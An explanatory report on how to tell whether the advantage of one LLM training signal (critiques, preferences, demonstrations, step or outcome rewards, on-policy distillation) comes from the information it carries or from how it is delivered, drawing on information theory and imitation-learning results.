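# Information or feedback mechanism? How to read comparisons of critiques, preferences, demonstrations and step rewards

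## What each training signal tells a model

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and avoid unwanted behaviour. This second stage, post-training, needs a training signal, which makes some responses more likely and others less likely. The signal can be a worked solution to copy, a verdict of right or wrong, a ranking of two responses or a written critique. It can come from a person, an answer key or another model. The model being trained is called the student, and a model that provides the signal is called the teacher.

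Researchers often report that one of these signals beats another, but the signals they compare usually differ in more than form. A critique tends to contain more than a verdict does, and it often comes from a source that has seen the answer. Its advantage may come from the task information, meaning what the signal reveals about the right answer, the right method or the place of an error, or from the feedback mechanism, meaning how that information reaches the model. The difference matters to anyone who pays for feedback, because a cheaper format with the same content should work as well if the information explains the advantage. If the mechanism explains it, developers can gain by delivering their existing content through a better one. Most experiments that try to separate the two date from 2025 and 2026 and train small models on mathematics.

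### One wrong sum, six signals

A student has to multiply 17 by 24. It splits the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, gets 340 and 78, and adds them to get 418. The second product should be 68, which makes the correct answer 408. Suppose the student calculated 4 × 7 = 28 but carried 3 instead of 2. It still added 340 and 78 correctly.

| Signal | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
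| Outcome label (a verdict on the final answer) | "Wrong" | 418 is not the answer | Which step failed, and what the answer is |
| Process label (a verdict on each step) | "Step 1 right, step 2 wrong" | The error lies in 17 × 4 = 78 | Why 78 is wrong, and what should replace it |
| Preference (a judgment that one response is better than another) | "Solution B is better than yours" | B ranks higher | Whether B is right, and what is wrong with the student's solution |
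| Critique without the answer | "Check the carry in 17 × 4" | The place and cause of the error | The values 68 and 408 |
| Critique with the answer | "17 × 4 is 68, not 78, so the total is 408" | The place of the error, the correction and the answer | How the carry went wrong |
| Demonstration (a complete response to reproduce) | "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" | A sound method and the answer | Where the student's own attempt went wrong |

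Of these signals, the preference is the hardest to pin down. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) points out that ranking one response above another reveals little about the quality of either. Solution B might end in the wrong answer, 398, and still be the better of the two. But the model also receives the text of B. If B is correct, the pair contains everything in the demonstration plus a wrong attempt to contrast with it. When a study finds that preferences beat demonstrations, the reason may simply be that the model trained on preferences received two texts instead of one.

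Borges and colleagues sort written feedback by content into four kinds: the learner's status (what it got right or wrong), the goal (the answer or a model solution), procedure (what to do next time) and peripheral background, such as an explanation of carrying in arithmetic. They treat the source of the feedback separately. In their scheme, a process label gives only status information and a demonstration gives only goal information, while a critique can combine all four kinds. They also criticize a 2016 comparison of ten types of dialogue feedback because the types overlapped in the information they gave, which limits what anyone can conclude from it.

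### How the signals enter training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the tokens of a target text, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and a target $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives "68" a probability of 0.2 after "17 × 4 =" in the table's demonstration, that position adds −ln 0.2, about 1.6, to the loss, and training raises the probability of 68. Any text can be the target, so the categories of training signal can overlap. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that start from a prompt, a critique and a revised response. Early versions discarded the critique and trained on the revision alone, so the critique reached the student as a demonstration, whatever the method was called.

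In reinforcement learning (RL) the student writes its own responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. To use preferences, developers usually first train a reward model on ranked pairs of responses. The reward model learns to score a single response, and the student is then trained to get higher scores. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the student on the pairs themselves. Developers can also use process labels to train a reward model that scores each step.

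Where a program can check the answer, no reward model is necessary: the program compares the student's last line with 408 and returns 1 or 0. A common algorithm for this setting, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each problem and turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the student tries 17 × 24 eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same value. Training on a wrong attempt therefore makes the correct step "17 × 20 = 340" less likely, along with the faulty 78. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing from the labels.

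On-policy distillation also starts from the student's own response, which is what "on-policy" means, but a teacher supplies its probability for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In the simplest version, the penalty on a token is the log of the student's probability minus the log of the teacher's. If the student gave 78 a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is ln 60, or about 4.1. But after "340 + 78 =", both models give 418 a high probability, so the wrong final answer gets almost no penalty. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a real case with the same pattern. A small student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The large teacher penalized the tokens that started the wrong lines of reasoning but not the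 wrong final answer.

So this kind of distillation locates errors, much as process labels do. Whether it also reveals the correction depends on which tokens it scores. The most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), scores only the token the student produced, which lowers the probability of 78 without pointing to 68. Comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary also shows the alternatives, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. They also cover on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra text in its context, such as the answer 408. That text is called privileged information because the student will not have it at test time.

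### Four differences in one comparison

Thinking Machines reproduces a result from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. A student model that scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, reached 67.6% with RL, which took 17,920 hours of processor time, and 74.4% with on-policy distillation, which took 1,800 hours. The result is an excellent guide to which method to run, but it is nearly useless as evidence about forms of feedback, because the distilled student got a score on every token instead of one per attempt, its scores drew on another model's competence, and it trained on a different objective.

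A comparison like this can change four things at once. The first is what the signal reveals, as in the table above. The second is how much the source knows. A critic with the answer key and a critic without it can write in exactly the same format, but the one without it may object to a correct step such as 17 × 20 = 340. The third is the form and objective of training, since the same corrected solution can be an SFT target, the preferred half of a pair, or context given to a self-distillation teacher. The fourth is whose attempts the training uses. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, make a related distinction between feedback on behaviour the human has observed and feedback on hypothetical behaviour, which includes demonstrations.

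Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that people discuss training methods by the name of the algorithm, which obscures this last choice. Nie damaged a 0.6-billion-parameter model with overly aggressive SFT, then used it as the teacher for on-policy distillation. The student scored 46.6% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with the teacher's 42.0%. This result is suggestive, but the base model had scored 44.8% before the damage, and the experiment covers only one small model.

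*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a more tightly controlled comparison of two ways to train a model to shorten its reasoning. Both sampled eight responses per question, kept the correct ones under a length limit, and used the ordinary SFT loss. One drew fresh responses from the current student throughout, while the other worked through a fixed batch before drawing a new one. The fixed-batch version shortened the reasoning only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy. Better information about the task is unlikely to explain the difference, since both versions trained on short correct solutions from some recent version of the same student.

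A difference in the amount of data can also be mistaken for a difference in feedback mechanism. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the popular claim quoted in their title by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and testing it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on these other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem fell short of that. But RL had drawn eight attempts per problem. When the researchers gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, it scored only slightly lower than RL. When they added incorrect attempts to match RL's total of about 138,000, the two were level. However, some of the SFT solutions came from the model that RL had already trained, so the result shows that SFT can absorb what RL found, but not that SFT could have done without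 it.

Education researchers encountered this confound when they compared teaching media. In 1983 Richard Clark reviewed these studies and, by Kozma's account, attributed every apparent advantage of a medium to the method or content that came with it. In Clark's view, media were "mere vehicles that deliver instruction". Kozma disagreed, and Thompson (2017) writes in *The "Media Debate"* that the field never settled the matter.

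Studies of human learners suggest that the content of feedback matters more than how it is delivered. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations for reward or punishment, 0.46 for feedback that gave the right answer, and 0.99 for feedback rich in information. Effects did not differ significantly between oral, written and machine-delivered feedback. However, these comparisons are between studies with different pupils and tasks, and the 0.99 figure rests on 42 of nearly a thousand effects.

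### Splitting a gain into parts

To measure how much of a gain comes from content and how much from mechanism, an experimenter needs to vary the two separately. With two kinds of content and two mechanisms, that takes four training runs. The scores below are invented.

| | SFT on the text | Self-distillation, with the text shown to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only ("408") | 40 | 42 |
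| Worked solution | 48 | 52 |

A paper that compared SFT on bare answers with self-distillation from worked solutions would report a 12-point win for self-distillation. The two missing runs change the picture. Write $Y$ for the score, with subscripts for the content (low or high) and the mechanism (A for SFT, B for self-distillation). Then

$$Y_{\text{high},B} - Y_{\text{low},A} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{high},A} - Y_{\text{low},A})}_{\text{content: } 8} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{low},B} - Y_{\text{low},A})}_{\text{mechanism: } 2} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{high},B} - Y_{\text{high},A} - Y_{\text{low},B} + Y_{\text{low},A})}_{\text{interaction: } 2}.$$

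The worked solution adds 10 points when the student learns by self-distillation and 8 under SFT, and the interaction is the 2-point difference. Many studies run only three of the four cells, so the measured effect of whichever factor changed last includes the interaction. If the experimenter improves the content first and then switches the mechanism, the measured effects are 8 points for content and 4 for the mechanism. In the opposite order, they are 10 for content and 2 for the mechanism.

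Demographers and economists have long split gaps between populations in much this way, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows how their methods are related. In wage studies, the part of a pay gap that measured differences between workers don't explain is not necessarily discrimination, because it also includes the effects of any differences nobody measured. Similarly, the gap that remains after an experimenter has matched the obvious content is not necessarily due to mechanism, because the source may still have known more.

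There is a content effect if the score changes when only the content changes, for instance when someone deletes the answer from a critique and leaves the rest alone. A placebo control goes further by removing all useful content while keeping the form. There is a mechanism effect if scores still differ in a matched comparison, where both signals carry the same information or come from equally informed sources. Content and mechanism interact if the same content improves the score much more under one mechanism than under another.

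A signal's advantage is *mostly information* if most of it disappears once the signals being compared carry the same content, and *mostly mechanism* if most of it remains. It is *both* if each contributes a substantial share, or if the content helps only with a particular mechanism. It is *undetermined* if the study changed content and mechanism together, or if the differences are no bigger than the noise between runs. In the invented grid, the advantage is mostly information, because content accounts for 8 to 10 of the 12 points whichever of the two is changed first.

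### Why the split is imperfect

All this assumes that the mechanism can be changed without changing the content, which is sometimes impossible. Process labels give one verdict per step, while outcome labels give one per solution. This difference in form also changes the information. If a solution goes wrong at 17 × 4, step labels show where the error is and an outcome label does not, even when both come from the same answer key. A gain from step labels therefore counts at least partly as an effect of information, though a reader who treats granularity as a matter of form will attribute the same gain to mechanism.

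How much even the simplest label tells a model is debatable. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes a theoretical analysis in which a reward of zero rules out only the response that received it, so critiques carry strictly more information than rewards. That seems too strict for the running example, because a learner given the information that the checker looks only at the last line could rule out every solution ending in 418. Measuring information in bits makes such claims more precise, but the number of bits still depends on the learner's prior assumptions.

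Removing the answer from a critique is also harder than it sounds. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a critique without the answer, the answer without a critique, and a generic instruction to check the reasoning and redo it. To keep the answer out of the first version, its critic drops any feedback item that contains the reference answer when the student's own solution does not. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove intermediate results. For 17 × 24, it would drop "so the total is 408" but keep "17 × 4 is 68", which leaves the student one easy addition away from the answer.

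The same feedback can give different students different amounts of information. Borges and colleagues list the novelty of the information to the learner as a separate dimension. A student that usually multiplies correctly on a second try needs only the word "wrong", so the rest of the critique adds very little. A weaker student may be unable to use a hint about the carry and need the 68 spelled out. The conclusion that an effect is mostly due to information may therefore hold for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a much stronger one given the same feedback.

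## What theory says about equal information

A matched comparison needs some way to tell when two signals carry the same task information, and information theory offers a measure. Let $B$ be the correct behaviour, which the learner doesn't know, let $S$ be the signal, and let $K$ be everything the learner already knows. The information in the signal is the mutual information

$$I(B; S \mid K) = H(B \mid K) - H(B \mid K, S),$$

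where $H$ is entropy, the learner's remaining uncertainty in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A signal that only confirms what the student already knew is worth zero bits, however long it is.

### Counting bits

A signal that can take $n$ values can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits. An outcome label and a preference each have two possible values, so each can carry at most one bit. In a ten-step solution, the first error can be at any of the ten steps, or there can be no error. A label that marks the position of the first error therefore has 11 possible values and can carry at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits.

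These are upper limits, and real labels often carry much less information. An outcome label carries a full bit only when the student succeeds half the time. It carries at most 0.81 bits when the student succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, and at most 0.08 bits when it succeeds on 1%. If a student solves half its ten-step problems and its first errors are spread evenly across the steps, the position label carries up to 2.7 bits, including the one bit that an outcome label would also give.

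Demonstrations can carry far more bits, but not all of them are about the task. In the earlier example, the student gave "68" a probability of 0.2, so seeing that token provides $-\log_2 0.2$, or about 2.3 bits. A 200-token solution that averages half a bit per token provides 100 bits. That total includes everything in the text that the student couldn't predict, even whether the writer chose "17 × 20 = 340" or "Start with 17 × 20, which is 340", a choice of style that reveals nothing about multiplication.

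Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue from this difference in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. With $k$ attempts at a problem, RL provides at most $k$ bits of relevant information, but the reward carries those bits separately from the noise in the attempts. Nothing in a demonstration marks which of its features matter, so SFT has to absorb all of them. If that is right, SFT should need more capacity than RL. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics by training very few parameters. With 13 parameters, RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91% and SFT to 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%.

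Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 208 bits, so a large improvement on this test can fit into less space than a sentence of text. The comparison with SFT is weaker evidence because the demonstrations did not come from the student. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that results may change when a model trains on its own outputs. The experiment is still a good reason not to rank signals by the raw number of bits in their text.

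Researchers do rank them that way. *SRPO* (2026), in its theoretical analysis, makes a common argument that an outcome reward gives a roughly constant number of bits per attempt, while on-policy distillation gives a number that grows with the length of the response, since every token gets a score. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two positions in a response can call for nearly the same change to the model, and that other changes may reflect accidents of a single response. Counting tokens can therefore greatly overstate the reusable signal. A more basic problem with the argument comes from a theorem about processing.

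### Processing adds no information

The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a signal can increase its information about something else. If the learner sees only $g(S)$, some processed version of the signal, then

$$I(B; g(S) \mid K) \le I(B; S \mid K).$$

The inequality also holds if $g$ adds random noise.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, apply it to reward models. Suppose annotators compare 10,000 pairs of responses. Their choices contain at most 10,000 bits about what they want. A reward model trained on those choices can't contain more information about what they want, and neither can the millions of scores it later assigns. Sampling new responses from the student adds no information either, because they come from the student itself. In terms of information, training through a reward model can at best equal training on the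 pairs directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same solution under idealised conditions, where optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences. In practice, training through a reward model often works better, which they attribute mainly to the reward model being easier to learn than the policy.

The condition on $K$ matters because the reward model may start from a stronger pretrained model than the student does. Its scores then also reflect information from the stronger model, and the student can learn things that were never in the annotators' choices. Two methods that use the same preference data can therefore give the student different information.

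The inequality also applies to automatic checkers. However many attempts at 17 × 24 a program grades, its verdicts can't reveal more about that problem than the number 408 does. The same limit applies to self-distillation, because the teacher computes its scores from weights the student already has and from the extra text in its context. A thousand token scores therefore contain no more information about the task than that text. *SRPO* uses a reflection as the extra text. Its per-token scores may well make learning faster, but they can't do so by providing a thousand times more information about the task. The argument from token counts is more plausible when the teacher is a separate and more capable model.

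### Usable information

Taken literally, the definition makes every signal in the earlier table worth zero bits. The problem "17 × 24" already determines the answer, so a learner with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it. Most of the experiments on feedback use mathematics problems, and a measure that gives zero for all of them isn't much use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes account of the learner's limits. They start from a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the learner is able to use, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $S$ is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family,

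$$H_{\mathcal V}(B \mid S) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log f[S](B)\right],$$

and usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without $S$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(S \to B) = H_{\mathcal V}(B \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(B \mid S).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message determines the plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with anything you might predict. But a language model can predict a great deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted one. Decrypting the message therefore increases usable information without increasing mutual information.

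The measure also quantifies the earlier point that a weak student may need the 68 spelled out. Suppose, using invented figures, that over many problems like 17 × 24 such a student's best predictions leave 6 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The hint "check the carry" might leave it at 6 bits, while "17 × 4 is 68" reduces it to 1. For a stronger student, both hints might reduce it to 1. The vaguer hint then doesn't help the weak student, but helps the stronger one as much as the explicit hint does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that a representation can hold a lot of total information but offer little to a linear predictor if it encodes its target in a highly nonlinear way.

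This complicates the distinction between information and mechanism. Suppose someone rewrites a reference solution (a known correct solution attached to the problem) as comments on the student's own attempt, and the student then learns more. If the writer adds no knowledge, ordinary information hasn't increased, so the gain counts as an effect of the mechanism. By the measure of Xu and colleagues, it may be a gain in information. Both descriptions are right, but it is important to use one consistently. In this report, making content easier to use counts as mechanism.

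Usable information is also easier to estimate. Mutual information is hard to estimate for data as complicated as text, but Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples with a bounded error if the family of predictors isn't too complex. An experimenter could train one predictor with the critiques and one without, and compare their losses. This would measure how much the critiques help prediction when they are available, but a student doesn't have them at test time. What it retains from them depends on the training objective and on the solution gradient descent reaches.

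### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Bits put all signals on one scale, but to calculate them you need a model of how the person giving feedback behaves. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply one that covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, instructions and even switching a robot off. They treat each of these as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour by the robot, and the person is more likely to choose options whose behaviour has a higher reward $r$:

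$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}.$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random and carries no information.

The set contains two behaviours in a comparison and every behaviour the person could have shown in a demonstration. For the off switch, the options are to press it or do nothing, and $\psi$ maps them to "stop here" and "carry on as planned". The learner starts with beliefs about the reward and updates them by Bayes' rule after each choice, so the expected information in any type of feedback can be calculated with the same formula.

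A small case shows how this works. An assistant can give four replies, and its user wants exactly one of them. Let the wanted reply have reward 1 and the others 0, and let the user favour the wanted reply over any other by 9 to 1. A demonstration is then a choice among all four replies, and a comparison is a choice between two. The expected information, in bits, is:

| | All four replies equally likely | Only two replies still possible |
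|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Comparison of two replies | 0.27 | 0.53 |

At the start, the demonstration is worth about three times as much as the comparison, since a comparison of two random replies often leaves out the one the user wants. Once only two candidates remain, a comparison between them is worth more, because the user can no longer pick one of the other replies by mistake. Jeon and colleagues also found, in simulated environments, that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Experiments that report one winner may therefore mislead, because the ranking of two signals can reverse during training even if their format and source stay the same.

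The choice set also affects what a learner can infer from a critique. If a critic could have objected to any step and writes "check the carry in 17 × 4", the learner can infer that the step 17 × 20 = 340 was probably fine. The same comment gives the learner no information if the critic writes it under every solution. So two critiques with identical wording can differ in how much information they carry.

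Jeon and colleagues designed their model for robots that are unsure what people want, and it fits preference training better than it fits mathematics. In a mathematics problem, the goal is already known to be a correct answer. The student doesn't know how to reach it, and the model has no term for that. To apply the model, an experimenter also needs to know which options the person had in mind and how reliable the person is, and usually has to guess. Finally, gradient descent on a language model isn't Bayesian updating, which Jeon and colleagues describe as often intractable.

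### Outcome labels and process labels

The theory so far concerns the content of single signals. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, instead ask how much data a good algorithm needs with each kind of label when it learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each attempt has $T$ steps, and each step takes the learner from one state to another and earns a reward. Process supervision gives the learner every step's reward, while outcome supervision gives it only the total.

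To estimate step rewards from recorded totals, the learner chooses the reward function in a candidate set $\mathcal R$ whose step rewards add up most closely to those totals. It uses that function to fill in the missing step labels, then runs any algorithm meant for process supervision. Errors can cancel out within a total, however. A candidate that overrates step 3 by half a point and underrates step 7 by half a point fits the totals perfectly, but it might badly misjudge a new policy that takes step 3 more often.

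The theorem limits this damage. With $n$ recorded attempts, the error in the estimated value of any new policy $\pi$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant, at most

$$T^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that produced the data. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function and that the recorded attempts are independent samples from one policy.

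The proof works because different paths pass through the same state. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the data contain all four combinations. If the candidate is off by +0.5 on one way in and −0.5 on the other, no error on a way out can cancel both, so some of the totals will be wrong and the mistake will show up in the fit. If the candidate fits well, its errors before and after any state that is common in the data must therefore each be nearly constant. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C$ times as often. The error from changing policy therefore depends on $C$, which compares visits at single steps rather than over whole attempts. If the new policy favours certain actions by a factor of 2 at each of ten steps, whole attempts can differ in probability by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, while $C$ can stay at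 2 if the paths keep merging.

In a language model, two different openings never lead to the same state, because the state is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of states then amounts to coverage of entire responses. The factor of 1,024 therefore applies again in the setting that motivated the question. One could define states more coarsely, for example by treating all partial solutions that have established 17 × 20 = 340 as equivalent, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a grouping.

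A problem that is "no harder, up to polynomial factors" can still require many more attempts, since the number of attempts in the bound grows with $T^3$, which is a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Human process labels often mark whether a step is logically valid, which no number of outcome labels would reveal, because a solution with two errors that cancel out still gets the right answer.

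Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences, with an extra factor in the error that grows as $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. For $V = 1$ the factor is about 7, and for $V = 5$ it is about 22,000. They regard this growth as inherent in the standard model of preferences. It makes sense because when one response is far better than the other, the verdict is nearly certain in advance and so carries almost no information.

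A program can also produce step labels by restarting from a given step many times and checking the final answers. These labels add no outside information to the checker's verdicts, by the data-processing inequality. Jia and colleagues prove that it is safe to reward a step by how much it improves the expected outcome. However, rewarding it by the expected outcome itself can make a clearly inferior policy look best.

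*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that covers learners that choose their own attempts. It again shows that outcome rewards nearly match step rewards when a coverage measure is small. But it also constructs two-step problems, with a reward that depends on $d$ unknown numbers, where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially in $d$ with outcome rewards and no faster than $d^2$ with step rewards. The two results are compatible because the constructed problems have poor coverage, which means the measure is large. Whether step labels are necessary or just convenient therefore depends on the task, and experiments on real solutions are needed to find out which case applies.

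### Fixed demonstrations and interactive correction

Another pair of signals differs in whether the expert or the learner performs the task. In imitation from fixed demonstrations, the expert performs it and the learner copies each action, as in SFT. In interactive correction, the learner performs it and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The best-known such method is DAgger, a forerunner of on-policy distillation. With either signal, an attempt of $T$ steps yields $T$ actions from the same expert, so this is close to a matched comparison.

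Researchers have traditionally favoured interaction because a learner that copies demonstrations has never seen the situations its own mistakes lead to, so one mistake may cause another. In a 100-step task with up to one point per step, where a single mistake loses at most one point if the expert then takes over, the older guarantee for DAgger, an interactive method, was 100 times better than the one for copying.

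Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of this difference came from the analysis. They consider a learner that minimises the logarithmic loss, the same loss that SFT uses, over a set $\Pi$ of policies. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

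$$8R\, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the highest possible total reward and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss to about 1% of $R$, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an attempt. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. A learner that matches the expert throughout 95% of the expert's attempts will also match it throughout 95% of its own, so it can lose at most 5% of $R$. Errors may accumulate after the first disagreement, but the bound already counts the whole attempt as lost.

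Foster and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. On some problems, no method, interactive or not, does better than copying by more than a constant factor, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Interaction therefore has no general advantage under their assumptions, which include a policy that shares its parameters across steps, as a transformer does. If each step had separate parameters, DAgger could still do better than copying. The guarantees are weaker for experts that act partly at random, but interaction still has no general advantage.

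Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with their theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow significantly as the task went from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow with length in a small language task that involved closing brackets in the right order. They explain that longer sequences require a more complex expert, and a rough measure of network complexity rose accordingly. In all these experiments the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly.

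This is the assumption that real training is most likely to break. A small student usually can't reproduce a large teacher, and under one common way of measuring the mismatch, the dependence on length returns. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which interaction outperforms copying demonstrations by an arbitrarily large margin. The expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step, so an interactive learner can learn the correction without mastering the first move. They call the example somewhat contrived, though it doesn't seem far-fetched that a small model could be unable to follow its teacher's elegant solution but able to learn to fix its own clumsy one. Swamy and colleagues are more doubtful that language models benefit from practice at recovery, since a model that can only append tokens has no obvious way to undo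 a mistake unless it learns to backtrack.

The theorem also assumes that the expert is competent. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) adapts interactive correction to language models, using as the teacher the student itself with access to feedback such as error messages. The paper's central assumption is that this teacher earns at least as much expected reward as the student does without the feedback. This is plausible when the feedback is an accurate error message, but much less so when it is a critique that objects to a correct step. In Foster and colleagues' comparison, the same expert provides both signals, but in self-distillation the teacher's quality depends on the content of the feedback, so an experiment that changes the feedback also changes the expert.

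## Demonstrations, rankings and critiques from the same AI teacher

In 2023, developers of open chatbots often used GPT-3.5 to write demonstrations for SFT, then used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to rank pairs of responses for preference training. The preference training usually brought a large improvement, but comparing the two stages doesn't isolate the effect of rankings, because the rankings also came from a stronger model.

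### GPT-4 as both writer and judge

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, had the stronger model write demonstrations too. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, and collected new responses from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The student models were pretrained Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models.

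In the preference pipeline, the student first learned from demonstrations for 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 or Claude chose between the demonstration writer's response and the student's, and the student then learned from these choices through direct preference optimisation. In the simpler alternative, the student learned only from demonstrations, which covered all the prompts.

They scored the students by their win rate on AlpacaEval, which is how often a judge model rates a student's response above an older GPT-3 model's across 805 instructions. The judge was always the model that had ranked the training pairs, and it used the same prompt, so preference training had prepared students for this test. The choice of judge may also have helped students that copied GPT-4, since a judge may score text like its own more highly.

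When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, rankings by GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most students, though by much less for Llama 7B. But students trained only on demonstrations by GPT-4 or Claude did as well or better in every case. For Mistral 7B, Sharma and colleagues report a gain of 14.4 points from GPT-4's rankings and about 20 from GPT-4's demonstrations, compared with a student trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations. When they used the rankings with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the gain was at most 3.4 points, and they suspect their limited computing budget was the reason.

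The two signals in this comparison have the same source but not the same content, because a demonstration by GPT-4 contains far more information than a ranking by GPT-4. Another of their experiments comes closer to matching both. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and also ranked them against the student's responses, so every student received GPT-4's responses to the same prompts. Some students copied all of these responses, while others received most of them in ranked pairs with the student's own. The rankings added little or nothing in this experiment. GPT-4 presumably ranked its own response above a small student's nearly every time, so the rankings carried almost no information. The second group still had the preference objective and the contrast with the student's own response, but these gave no clear advantage over copying.

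Under this report's definitions, the original advantage of AI rankings therefore came mostly from information. However, Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT and only one for direct preference optimisation, which may have slightly hurt the preference pipeline's results.

The paper illustrates the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses are typically around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. Copying 500,000 of the teacher's responses gives a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 ranked pairs of the student's, because the pairs contain hardly any excellent responses for training to reinforce. Rankings could do better if the student sometimes produced responses better than the teacher's. This explanation fits the runs in which GPT-4 ranked responses by weaker models, but it doesn't explain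 why rankings added so little when the pairs included GPT-4's own responses.

It also made little difference whose responses the judge ranked. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with rankings of its own responses and 68.5% with rankings of Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, where the gains of preference training over SFT are well documented. People writing thousands of responses may lack the time or knowledge to write excellent ones, but they can still prefer a detailed and insightful response when they see it. Their rankings may therefore contain knowledge about quality that their demonstrations lack. Ranking also takes people less work than writing, whereas a language model may use more computation to read two long responses than to write one.

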